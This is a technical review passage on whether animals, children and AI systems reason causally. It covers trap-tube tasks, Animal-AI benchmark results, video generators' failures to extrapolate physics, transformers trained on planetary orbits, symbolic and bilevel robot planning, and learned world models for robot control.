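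A chimpanzee that keeps pushing food away from an upside-down trap may still understand how the trap works. Nothing can fall in, so the food comes out whichever way the chimpanzee pushes, and the habit does no harm. One better control puts a working trap on one side of the food and a similar-looking trap that doesn't work on the other, so the rule "push away from the trap" no longer picks a direction. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* adapted this design for pet dogs, which can't handle sticks. Each dog tilted the tube by its handles for 50 trials, and the working trap changed sides from trial to trial. A dog could still learn by trial and error which trap to avoid, so its early choices are better evidence of causal reasoning than its later ones.

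Failure on such a task can also be misleading. Parrots have failed most versions of the trap tube, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that a simple habit, such as favouring one side, might hide an understanding of cause and effect. A parrot that always goes left gets about half of the trials right, whatever it knows about traps. To reduce the effect of such habits, one group replaced the tube with a table on which parrots push the food container directly with their beaks. Great apes did better with a wider tube that let them use the stick in another way, and *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* counts studies with modified tubes as the strongest evidence that apes understand the task. A control task therefore has to remove both shortcuts and difficulties unrelated to causation.

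### Children, trained agents and language models in Animal-AI

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) brought these methods to software agents. It introduced a simulated three-dimensional arena in which an agent looks for green and yellow balls and avoids red zones. The 900 test tasks are divided into ten levels, each with 30 tasks in three variants. Level 6 repeats easier tasks with changes that should make no difference, such as different wall colours. Level 10 tests causal reasoning and includes a version of the trap tube with two movable blocks, only one of which knocks the reward into a red zone when pushed.

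More than 60 teams entered agents in a 2019 competition without seeing the tasks beforehand. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared the entrants with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who did 40 of the tasks. Overall, the children did significantly better than the best agents, although the top two entrants beat them at simple food retrieval.

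Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, later trained two standard learning systems, Dreamer-v3 and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), on the test tasks themselves. Dreamer-v3 learns a world model and uses it to improve its policy, while PPO learns a policy without one. Each trained for 25 million steps, eventually on one variant of each of the 300 tasks. The researchers then worked out where the two systems would have placed among 64 agents.

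| Agent | Preparation | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr (competition winner) | Customised PPO, 70 million steps on its developer's own tasks | 1 |
| ironbar | Customised PPO, 20 million steps on its developer's own tasks | 2 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25 million steps on the test tasks | 25 |
| Hand-written rules | None | 27 |
| Random actions | None | 60 |
| PPO | 25 million steps on the test tasks | 61 |

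Dreamer-v3 scored higher than PPO when both were trained in the same way, possibly because of its world model. But the two best agents used versions of PPO and hadn't seen the test tasks, so the choice of training tasks and other design decisions seem to have mattered more. Dreamer-v3 and PPO had practised on the test tasks and still scored lower, so practising on a test doesn't guarantee a good score. Low scores at level 10 are hard to interpret because that level was difficult for every group, including the children, as were the levels on hidden objects and comparing quantities.

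Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks as the children. The models steered the simulated animal by writing short scripts of moves and turns, and received one image after each script. Each model attempted every task three times, giving 12 trials per level. The models completed some tasks at levels 1 and 2 but succeeded only occasionally at higher levels. The children did better at all ten levels, and the models did not beat the ten best competition agents at any level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no clear overall difference on the first three levels, though GPT-4o improved enough at level 3 to reach the lower part of the children's range.

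These scores are weak evidence about causal reasoning. The models often lined up with the reward and then narrowly missed it. A model that turned 180 degrees in one script could fail to notice a reward beside it, because it saw nothing during the turn. The study also limited the models to 30 scripts per task, whereas the children had only the time limit. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning that some tasks were meant to test. All three models date from 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

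### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Testing transfer properly requires knowing what was in the agent's training data, which is rarely possible with commercial models. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore trained video generators from scratch on videos of simulated balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell. The networks had 22 million to 456 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each network received the first three frames of a new video, enough to work out the speed of every ball, and generated the rest.

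The researchers measured the average difference between each ball's speed in the generated video and its correct speed. When balls moved at constant speed and their sizes and speeds were within the training range, a 310-million-parameter network trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring tool produced on correct videos. When sizes and speeds were outside that range, the network's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the out-of-range error. For a smaller network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

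Further experiments suggested that the networks were copying similar training cases. When the training videos included only very slow and very fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed tended to drift towards one of the trained speeds. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, the networks handled the speeds in between correctly. Another network was trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round, presumably because a fast ball moving left was the closest match.

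The researchers also tested which features took priority when they conflicted. They trained a network on videos of balls in one colour and squares in another, then had it continue a video in which the colours were swapped. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape. Similar comparisons gave an order of priority of colour, size, speed and shape, even though colour has no effect on how the objects move.

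The results were more encouraging for new combinations of objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars, jars and other balls, giving 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten for testing, trained the largest network on some of the others, and had people mark the generated videos that looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Wrong-looking videos, familiar combinations | Wrong-looking videos, new combinations |
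|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations included every pair of object types, so a network that had learned how each pair interacts should have done better on new groups of four. The number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. But the error on familiar combinations was only 3% even with the smallest set, which suggests that the network lacked variety in its training videos. *Apple-π* (2026) found a related weakness in more recent video models, which did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in turn than when it involved one.

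The training videos alone did not determine the right answer in the out-of-range test, because no set of videos can rule out a law that changes just beyond the highest speed in the set. People expect a ball to keep its speed partly because of everything else they have seen, whereas these networks were trained only on the experiment's videos. The experiment shows that the networks do not favour the simple law over other laws that fit the same videos, but it doesn't establish what a generator trained on a vast range of real video would do.

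Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested three such pretrained generators: LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B-I2V and DynamiCrafter. They requested different values of a physical quantity, such as gravity or the bounciness of a ball, and measured the value from the object's motion in the generated video. They ran each request with several random seeds, which set the generator's starting noise. A generator that copies the nearest familiar case should get ordinary values right and fail only on unusual ones. In two of the three generators, the motion instead depended on the seed and not on the requested value, even when that value was ordinary. For example, CogVideoX produced nearly the same gravity for a given seed whether the request was for 5 or 15 metres per second squared.

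Averaging over seeds would hide this, because the average is a smooth middle value that no individual video follows. It also means that testers running paired tests have to keep the seed fixed as well as the scene. One weakness of the study is that CogVideoX received its gravity requests as text, so it may have failed to connect the words with the motion. The scenes were also much plainer than the videos these generators were trained on, and only a quarter of DynamiCrafter's ordinary bouncing-ball clips showed motion clear enough to measure.

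*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for still images. When the task was to place an object, accuracy was 97.4% for new positions between the training positions, but fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training range to 11% at 5.8 pixels. However, the models beat a rule that always returns the nearest training value at all but one of the out-of-range object sizes, so they were not simply copying. These results support Kang and colleagues' finding that these models extrapolate badly, but not their explanation as a general account of why.

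### Orbits without Newton

A network can predict almost perfectly without learning the mechanism. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

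Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newton's mechanics.

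A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so positions alone aren't enough to work out the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore supplied two true force values for each test system, so the network only had to predict how the force changed with distance. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

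A transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. To test whether it had learned the board, researchers gave it small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position of the pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating different move sequences that reach the same position alike, and 0.62 for treating different positions differently. It tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. Its training only required it to tell apart positions that allow different next moves.

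An untrained transformer scored 0.71 for treating identical Othello positions alike, so learning the game had not improved that score. But the trained network had clearly learned something useful about the board. On a new task, judging which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

Vafa and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets and the force at 10 of the 450 moments in each orbit, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining moments were poor, but this was a small test of models from 2025.

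Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, blaming much of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues represented space. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Without a good representation of position, it could hardly calculate distance, let alone force. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks robust, and varied how many past positions they received as input.

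| Positions the network can see | How well a probe reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) | How well a probe reads the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

An R² of 1 means that the probe predicts the quantity perfectly. When the network is given many past positions, it apparently fits an ellipse to them, as Kepler did. When it is given only two, it can't fit an ellipse and calculates the force instead.

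This shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian force, but the remedy suits an especially simple case. All of Liu and colleagues' planets orbit the same sun, so two positions are enough to determine the next. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varies by a factor of ten and can't be inferred from two positions. The new evidence also comes from probes, which detect what a network contains but don't test what it would do with a new task.

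### A difference of degree or of kind?

These experiments leave open what counts as causal reasoning. On one view, it is a matter of degree. An agent reasons causally to the extent that it keeps behaving well in new conditions, and a tester can only measure that extent. The recovery theorems fit this view because they depend only on what an agent can do. On the other view, an agent must contain something that corresponds to the mechanism and use it to get the answer. Liu and colleagues come close to this view when they call good prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

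A detail of Vafa and colleagues' experiment supports the first view. To check that their method could find Newton's law, they applied it to a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. For each new state, this model looked up the two most similar stored states and used their forces. The method recovered the law in all five samples, even though the model contained no law. The model passed because it measured similarity by the variables that determine the force, whereas Kang and colleagues' networks relied primarily on colour. Copying cases and following a law are therefore not complete opposites, and much depends on what the agent treats as similar.

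Supporters of the second view can answer that the comparison model was tested only close to its stored states. If a planet is twice as far from its sun as the farthest stored planet, and the masses are the same, Newton's law gives a quarter of the force. The model's lookup would return roughly the force on the stored planet, which is about four times too high. On this view, only a system that contains the mechanism stays accurate at any distance. If the difference is one of degree, every system should become gradually less accurate as conditions become less familiar.

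Liu and colleagues' two kinds of network suggest another test, which is to knock the planet off course and compare their predictions. The network with the long history predicts ordinary orbits more accurately, but it should go wrong after the knock because it fits a curve to earlier positions, which belong to an ellipse the planet has left. The network that calculates the force from the last two positions should recover once both come from after the knock. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

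The two views also differ on what happens when one mechanism changes. If somebody waxes the table, a robot that represents friction separately should learn the new value from only a few pushes, and then correctly predict how blocks slide when the table tilts. A robot that relies on stored cases would also need new examples of tilting. An experimenter could compare the robots by counting the examples each one needs, without looking inside either.

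## How do planners use explicit models of cause and effect?

The most direct way to give a robot separate mechanisms is to write one rule for each kind of action and have a search program combine the rules into plans. Planning programs have worked this way since STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971.

### Pressing a button that is out of reach

Each rule, called an operator, lists an action's preconditions (the facts that must hold before the action) and its effects (the facts that the action makes true or false). The facts come from predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of objects, such as Pressed(button).

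Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, study a simulated robot that has to press buttons with its gripper or with a stick. A simplified version of the task needs three operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PressByHand(button) | HandEmpty | Pressed(button) | – |
| PickUp(stick) | HandEmpty | Grasped(stick) | HandEmpty |
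| PressWithStick(button) | Grasped(stick) | Pressed(button) | – |

Write P for the preconditions, E⁺ for the facts that become true and E⁻ for those that become false. The action then turns the current set of true facts, s, into

s′ = (s \ E⁻) ∪ E⁺, provided that s contains all of P

where \ removes facts and ∪ adds them.

An operator is therefore a small causal model. Choosing the action is an intervention, and the formula predicts the result. A fact becomes true if the action adds it, false if the action deletes it, and otherwise stays the same. *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* also treats planning operators as descriptions of cause and effect.

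Suppose button 1 is within the arm's reach and button 2 is not. The robot starts with {HandEmpty} and has to make Pressed(1) and Pressed(2) true. The search tries actions whose preconditions hold and applies the formula after each one:

- Pressing button 1 by hand gives {HandEmpty, Pressed(1)}. Pressing button 2 by hand then reaches the goal, in two steps.
- Picking up the stick gives {Grasped(stick)}. Pressing each button with the stick then reaches the goal, in three steps.

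A search for the shortest plan returns the two-step plan, which the robot can't carry out. No predicate describes reach, so the operators predict that pressing button 2 by hand will work. Silver and colleagues call an abstraction like this "lossy", because it discards information that the decision may depend on.

### From symbols to movements

Task and motion planning catches such errors by searching over the symbolic steps and also over the continuous movements that carry them out. In bilevel planning, one of these searches runs inside the other. The procedure that Silver and colleagues use works as follows:

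1. The planner works out which facts are true at the start.
2. An outer search uses the operators to list symbolic plans that reach the goal.
3. For each step of a plan, a sampler proposes a specific target, such as holding the stick at a particular point.
4. The planner simulates the movement to check that the robot reaches the target and that nothing gets in the way.
5. If the check fails, the planner tries another sample, and goes back to earlier steps if necessary.
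6. If it has used up its samples, it moves on to the next symbolic plan.

A planner sometimes has to go back because a choice can pass its own check and still make a later step impossible. Suppose the arm reaches 60 cm, the stick is 50 cm long and button 2 is 95 cm away. The stick must extend at least 35 cm beyond the gripper, so the robot has to hold it within 15 cm of the near end. If the stick's holder blocks the nearest 10 cm, only grasps between 10 and 15 cm from that end will work. A grasp at 30 cm lifts the stick but leaves it 15 cm short of the button. Changing how the robot presses the button can't fix this, so the planner has to return to the previous step and change the grasp.

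If the sampler picks points along the stick at random, each grasp has a 10% chance of being suitable, and ten tries include at least one suitable grasp 65% of the time. The other 35% of the time, the planner gives up on a plan that would have worked. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Silver and colleagues improve the odds by training the samplers on successful demonstrations.

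They trained their system on tasks with one or two buttons and tested it on tasks with three or four. After 1,000 demonstrations, it solved 83.6% of the test tasks, compared with 0.2% for a network that imitated the same demonstrations without planning. However, the system had an exact simulator of each environment and the imitating network did not, so much of the gap may come from having a correct model. Allowing only one sample per step made the system worse in all four environments.

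### Why more objects make planning harder

The number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of objects. Suppose a planner tries the shortest plans first and treats each order of button presses as a separate plan. With n buttons, there are n! plans that use only the hand, which is 6 plans for three buttons, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Every plan that uses the stick is longer. If even one button is out of reach, all the hand-only plans fail. At a thousandth of a second per check, the planner would spend about an hour on ten buttons before it tried the stick.

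Silver and colleagues report that the button task was their hardest because so many of its symbolic plans were infeasible. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested bilevel planning on another version of the task in *KinDER*, a benchmark for physical reasoning. The planner succeeded 99% of the time with one button, 26% with three and never with ten.

One remedy is to add the predicate InReach(button) as a precondition of PressByHand, so that the planner would reject all of those plans without simulating any of them. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) notes more generally that too few predicates can make planning intractably slow.

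Predicates can't fully replace the geometric checks, though. Whether a grasp works depends on the holder, the distance to the button and anything else in the way. Ten objects form 45 pairs that might collide, and whether any pair does depends on the objects' exact positions. The designer has to decide which of these facts to express as predicates and which to leave to the simulation.

### A physics simulator as the causal model

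Some planners have no operators and rely on a physics simulator for all their predictions. A simulator resembles a structural causal model because it has equations of motion and explicit settings for mass, friction and starting positions, and a program can change one of these, keep the rest and run the scene again. A simulator could answer the earlier question about the stuck block by replaying the push with more force, if its settings for mass and friction were right.

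Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding*, proposed that people do something similar, using an "intuitive physics engine" that runs approximate simulations with some randomness to allow for what they can't see. A single such model fitted human judgements in five experiments and reproduced several of people's illusions and biases. The theory is still disputed. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites more recent experiments in which people seemed to rely on a quick, fairly inflexible mapping from what they saw to an answer. Simulation is useful for robotics whether or not the brain works this way.

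*Prompting with the Future* (Ning, Fang and Ma, 2025) builds its simulation from a handheld video of the robot's workspace. The software reconstructs the shapes in the scene, separates out the objects the robot may need to move and loads everything into a physics simulator as a "digital twin" of the workspace. The robot then plans by model predictive control, in which it simulates many possible movements, carries out the best one and repeats the process from the new state.

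For each movement, the system simulates 90 candidates and renders the results as images. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, picks the images that show the most progress towards the goal. The system then samples new candidates close to the selected ones, for three rounds in all. Because the simulation predicts the outcomes, the vision-language model only has to judge them.

In eight real tasks with ten trials each, the robot succeeded 47 times out of 80. A version that did not refine its samples over several rounds succeeded 11 times. π₀, a vision-language-action model that Ning and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations of each task, succeeded 9 times. Some success criteria were lenient. Watering a plant required only tilting the cup over the pot, and wiping up tea required only touching the spill with the sponge, so neither task tested whether the simulator could predict how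 liquids behave. Reconstructing each scene took about 20 minutes.

*CoEnv* (2026) uses a simulation to debug programs. Several depth cameras capture the scene, and a coding agent, Claude Code, writes a program for up to three robot arms and runs it in the simulation. If the program fails, the agent can look up exact positions and contacts to find out what went wrong, then rewrite the program. The real robots run only programs that have worked in the simulation. They succeeded in 70% of trials across five tasks, compared with 50% when a vision-language model chose one step at a time. Both versions used the same simulation, so the difference came from how they searched for a plan, not from how well they could predict its effects.

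Both systems have trouble with hidden properties. CoEnv assigns physical attributes by object category, so a full milk carton and an empty one would presumably get the same weight. In Ning and colleagues' trials, the gripper sometimes dropped objects because there was too little grip or friction.

One possible solution is to estimate mass and friction from video, as in *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015), which ran a physics engine with different values and looked for the ones that best explained the video. This requires footage in which the objects' motion reveals those properties.

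A planner can also consider several possible values for the physical settings. *VPTwin* (2026) simulates the robot's candidate actions under a range of randomly chosen settings. The results guide a learned video predictor, which the system uses to evaluate and refine a plan before the robot carries it out.

Robotics companies also build simulations from real scenes to train and test policies, as World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes. A policy trained this way can then run without the simulator.

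### Predicting a failed stack

A planner can also run its simulations in advance and summarise the results in a causal Bayesian network. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro first used such networks to explain failures. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, they used them to prevent failures.

The first experiment consisted of 40,000 simulated drops of one 5 cm cube onto another. Each drop had a random height and a random offset of up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis. This randomization makes each drop an intervention, so no outside factor can influence both the cube's position and the outcome. The network divides the offset along each axis into five ranges and the height into three, and stores a chance of success for each of the 75 combinations. If the chance for the next drop is too low, the method looks for the closest combination with a high enough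 chance and moves the cube there.

On 40,000 new simulated drops, 74% failed without corrections and 1.9% failed with them. The 74% is a weak baseline because the cube's positions were random, not chosen by a robot trying to stack well. Always centring the cube might have worked about as well as the network's corrections. The network could improve on that rule by moving the cube only when necessary, but it predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded.

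The second experiment added three cubes to a base cube, so that a badly placed cube might not bring the tower down until later. Without corrections, 81% of towers failed. A network trained only on single drops reduced the failure rate to 18%. A network that covered all three drops reduced it to 20%, even though it had 20 times as much training data.

The larger network helps explain delayed failures. In one test on a real robot, the first cube in each of three towers was too far to the left. One tower fell after the second cube and the other two after the third, and the method correctly traced the problem to the first cube.

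This experiment also showed how a learned network can leave out a real cause. Most of the drops started from about 1 cm, and the learning algorithm found no arrow from the height of the drop to success. In the first experiment, which had more high drops, the algorithm had found one. The physics was the same in both, but small differences in height had no measurable effect on the outcome.

Cannizzaro and colleagues point out that the network doesn't change after training, so the robot's designers have to train it again if the blocks change. With a physics simulator, they would only have to enter the new size and mass.

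### Who writes the model?

The main objection to explicit planners is that people have to write the model. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) notes that designers usually create the abstractions by hand. Huang and colleagues say that bilevel planning takes a lot of engineering work for the same reason. The button task needs three operators, but a household robot would need far more, and each would have to fit that robot's body and surroundings.

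Silver and colleagues' system learns its operators from demonstrations. It cuts each demonstration into segments wherever a contact begins or ends, then groups the segments that have the same effects. It replaces specific objects with placeholders, so pressing button 1 and pressing button 2 count as examples of one operator. The facts that changed become the effects, and the facts that held at the start of every example become the preconditions.

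This way of finding preconditions can pick up associations that aren't causes. If a lamp was on in every demonstration of pressing a button and the predicates include LampOn, the system will make it a precondition, and the robot won't press the button when the lamp is off. To remove the false precondition, the system needs an example of a successful press with the lamp off. Demonstrations may never include one, but a robot that can run its own trials could produce one.

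Predicates are harder to learn than operators because there are so many possible predicates. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) lists learned operators whose predicates have names like P3 and P14, which mean nothing to a reader who hasn't studied their definitions. Language models can suggest predicates that have meaningful names and reflect some common sense, but the suggestions may not suit the robot's situation.

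*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) tested using a vision-language model only to translate a scene and an instruction into a formal planning problem, which an ordinary planner then solved. This worked better than asking the model for the plan directly, but the translations still left out things shown in the images.

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a language model's proposals against demonstrations. The language model predicts how each action changes a proposed predicate, and the system trains a neural network to detect a property of the scene that changes in that way. If the network fits the demonstrations badly, the system returns that result to the language model, which revises its prediction. The system's success rates were two to four times those of methods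 that relied on the language model's suggestions alone.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) builds its model from the robot's own trials. The system starts with a set of skills, such as picking up and stacking, but no predicates or operators. It looks for two attempts at the same skill where its current model predicts success for both but one failed. The model must lack a predicate that distinguishes the two cases, so the system prompts GPT-5 to propose one. The system keeps the new predicate only if it helps explain the whole record of attempts.

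They compared the result with operators written by an expert, in a simulated kitchen:

| Source of the operators | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81.0% | 58.1% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0% | 40.0% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper with random trials | 4.0% | 0% | 100% |

The learned operators performed almost as well as the expert's on easy problems, which need at most 7 steps, but much worse on hard ones, which need up to 15. The choice of trials was essential. The last column is less informative because a planner that never finds a plan would get a perfect score on impossible problems.

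Ordinary operators also leave out changes that continue without the robot, such as water heating in a kettle. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents each such change as a process with a starting condition, a delay and an effect. A language model proposes starting conditions, and the system scores them by how simple they are and how well they explain the timing of events in its trials. Without the language model, the system could have to consider as many as 2⁵⁰ conditions for a single process.

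The learned models did at least as well as hand-written ones in four of five simulated environments. Liang and colleagues describe the learned models as structural causal models whose variables are the invented predicates. They tested the models only on planning, so the results don't show whether the models can be used to answer counterfactual questions correctly.

These systems reduce the work of writing a model, but people still have to supply parts of it:

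| System | What people supply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Predicates, an exact simulator, demonstrations | Operators, samplers, movement policies |
| Wang and colleagues | Skills, some predicates, an exact simulator, demonstrations | Other predicates, operators |
| Yang and colleagues | Skills, types of object, a signal of success or failure | Predicates, operators |
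| Liang and colleagues | Skills and their operators, basic predicates, one or two demonstrations | Other predicates, outside processes and their delays |

The learned models can also be incomplete. In one of Liang and colleagues' environments, the robot has to fill jugs from a tap without spilling any water. Water spills if the tap is on and there is either no jug under it or a full one. The system learned only the first condition. This may be partly because it groups events by what changed and learns one process for each group, and both kinds of spill produce the same change. A planner using this model will predict no spill when it leaves the tap running over a full jug. The gap is visible in the written rule, unlike a gap in a neural network's weights, and a person can correct it by adding the missing condition.

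## How do learned world models choose actions, and does causal structure help?

A neural world model replaces hand-written rules with a network that learns, from recordings, what follows each action. The robot can then search the network's predictions for a good plan. Engineers don't have to invent predicates, but they also can't find a missing condition, such as the rule about the full jug, by reading the network's weights.

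### Training on recorded actions

Each recorded step contains a state s (for example, camera images and joint positions), the robot's action a and the next state s′. Training adjusts the network F to reduce its average squared error:

average of ‖F(s, a) − s′‖²

Many models use an encoder to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, so that F predicts the next list instead of the next image. If the encoder turned every image into the same list, the predictions would be perfect but useless. One remedy is a contrastive objective, which penalises a prediction for being close to a list from the wrong moment as well as for being far from the right one. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) train some of their models this way in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*. Another remedy is to train the encoder first and then keep it fixed.

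A model can fit its recordings perfectly and still mislead a planner. Suppose that a person recorded the block pushes by remote control, after lifting each block by hand, and pushed the light blocks gently and the heavy ones hard. With the earlier probabilities, the gentle pushes in the recordings work 90% of the time and the hard ones 60%. A model that can't detect weight will learn these figures and prefer gentle pushes. For a block picked at random, though, a gentle push works only 55% of the time, as before, and a hard one does better:

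P(moves | do(hard)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that the recorded and interventional probabilities agree if two main conditions hold. The model's input must include everything that influenced the choice of action, and the recordings must include every action of interest in each situation. A hidden weight causes no mismatch if the operator doesn't know it either. Choosing pushes at random or recording what the operator felt would also prevent the mismatch.

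### Planning with a model that is slightly wrong

Most planners that use a world model rely on model predictive control. The planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted total reward:

maximise r(ŝ₁, a₀) + r(ŝ₂, a₁) + … + r(ŝ_H, a_{H−1}), where ŝ₀ is the observed state and each ŝₖ₊₁ = F(ŝₖ, aₖ)

The reward r might measure how close a block is to its target. A typical loop has five steps:

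1. Observe the current state.
2. Sample several hundred action sequences and predict the result of each.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest scores, sample new ones close to them, and repeat a few times.
4. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
5. Observe the new state and start again.

Long plans need very accurate predictions. If a model predicts each contact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets twenty in a row right with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. To get twenty in a row right 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% accuracy per contact.

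Errors can also accumulate faster than this, because after the first step the model works from its own predictions. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, a model of three bodies under gravity picked the true next state from a set of candidates 98% of the time, but picked the true state five steps ahead only 9% of the time. If the errors at each step had been independent, it would have been right about 90% of the time. In a simulated chemistry domain, the same kind of model was still right 99.9% of the time after ten steps. Contact is probably more like the gravity test, because a block that slides a few millimetres off course may miss the next block.

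Searching through many candidate actions makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose the model wrongly approves 2% of bad actions. If the planner considers 100 bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance that the model approves at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the planner favours actions the model approves. Yang, Sun and Zhao therefore propose training several models and lowering the scores of plans on which they disagree.

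Replanning after every action limits the effect of prediction errors, since each new observation corrects the model's estimate of the state. But replanning can't undo an action that has already made the goal unreachable. For example, a robot that grips a stick too near the middle may not detect the mistake until it tries to reach the button and falls short.

### Predicting features or predicting video

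A planner can predict features of a scene instead of every pixel. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict features of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network to predict how those features change with the robot's actions.

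The robot receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has features closest to the picture's. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. The researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, so the model never had to plan the whole task. Choosing each action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes when the researchers planned with a video generator.

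When the encoder compresses an image, it may discard information the planner needs. If a full carton and an empty one produce the same features, the planner cannot distinguish them. The successor, V-JEPA 2.1 (2026), locates objects in the scene more precisely, and researchers have begun to use it as a ready-made encoder in other robot systems.

Predicting video keeps more detail and can use existing video generators. 1X's *From Video to Action* describes a 14-billion-parameter video model for the company's humanoid robot, NEO. Given an instruction and a starting image, the model generates a video of the task being done. An inverse dynamics model then infers the actions that would lead from each image to the next, and the robot carries them out.

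This method starts from the desired result and works back to an action. A filter rejects videos that would require impossible movements, but a possible movement may still not have the effect the video shows.

The system in *tau0-wm* uses one network to propose movements and can use a second to evaluate them. The second network predicts a video of each proposed movement and estimates how much progress the robot would make, and the robot carries out the movement with the highest estimate. This network predicts the effect of an intervention, but its predictions can be correct only if it was trained on suitable actions.

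### World action models

World action models learn to predict future images and the robot's movements together. NVIDIA introduced one, GR00T 2, in November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). GR00T 2 was trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robots (Yi, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*). The model can learn from the human video, which contains no robot commands, by predicting what happens next.

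More human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks that the robot had never done, it succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations of each. The model therefore adapts quickly, but only the 40% measures how well it copes with a new task unaided.

The video company Runway released another such model, Praxis-1, with a research post dated 30 September 2026. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available*, the model learns how objects behave from large-scale video. It predicts the robot's actions from camera images, the robot's state and a task.

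A model trained to predict the future doesn't always do so when it acts. Generating video is slow, so FastWAM learns to predict video and movements together but generates only the movements when it runs on the robot. *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design and contrasts it with LingBot-VA 2.0, which keeps predicting features of the future while the robot moves. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a policy based on the company's Cosmos 3 model that can also output a video of what the cameras should see if the robot takes the chosen actions.

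| System | Is the future predicted during action? | What the prediction is for |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 with its robot predictor | Yes | Comparing possible actions |
| 1X's video model | Yes | Working out movements from the video |
| tau0-wm | Optional | Choosing between proposed movements |
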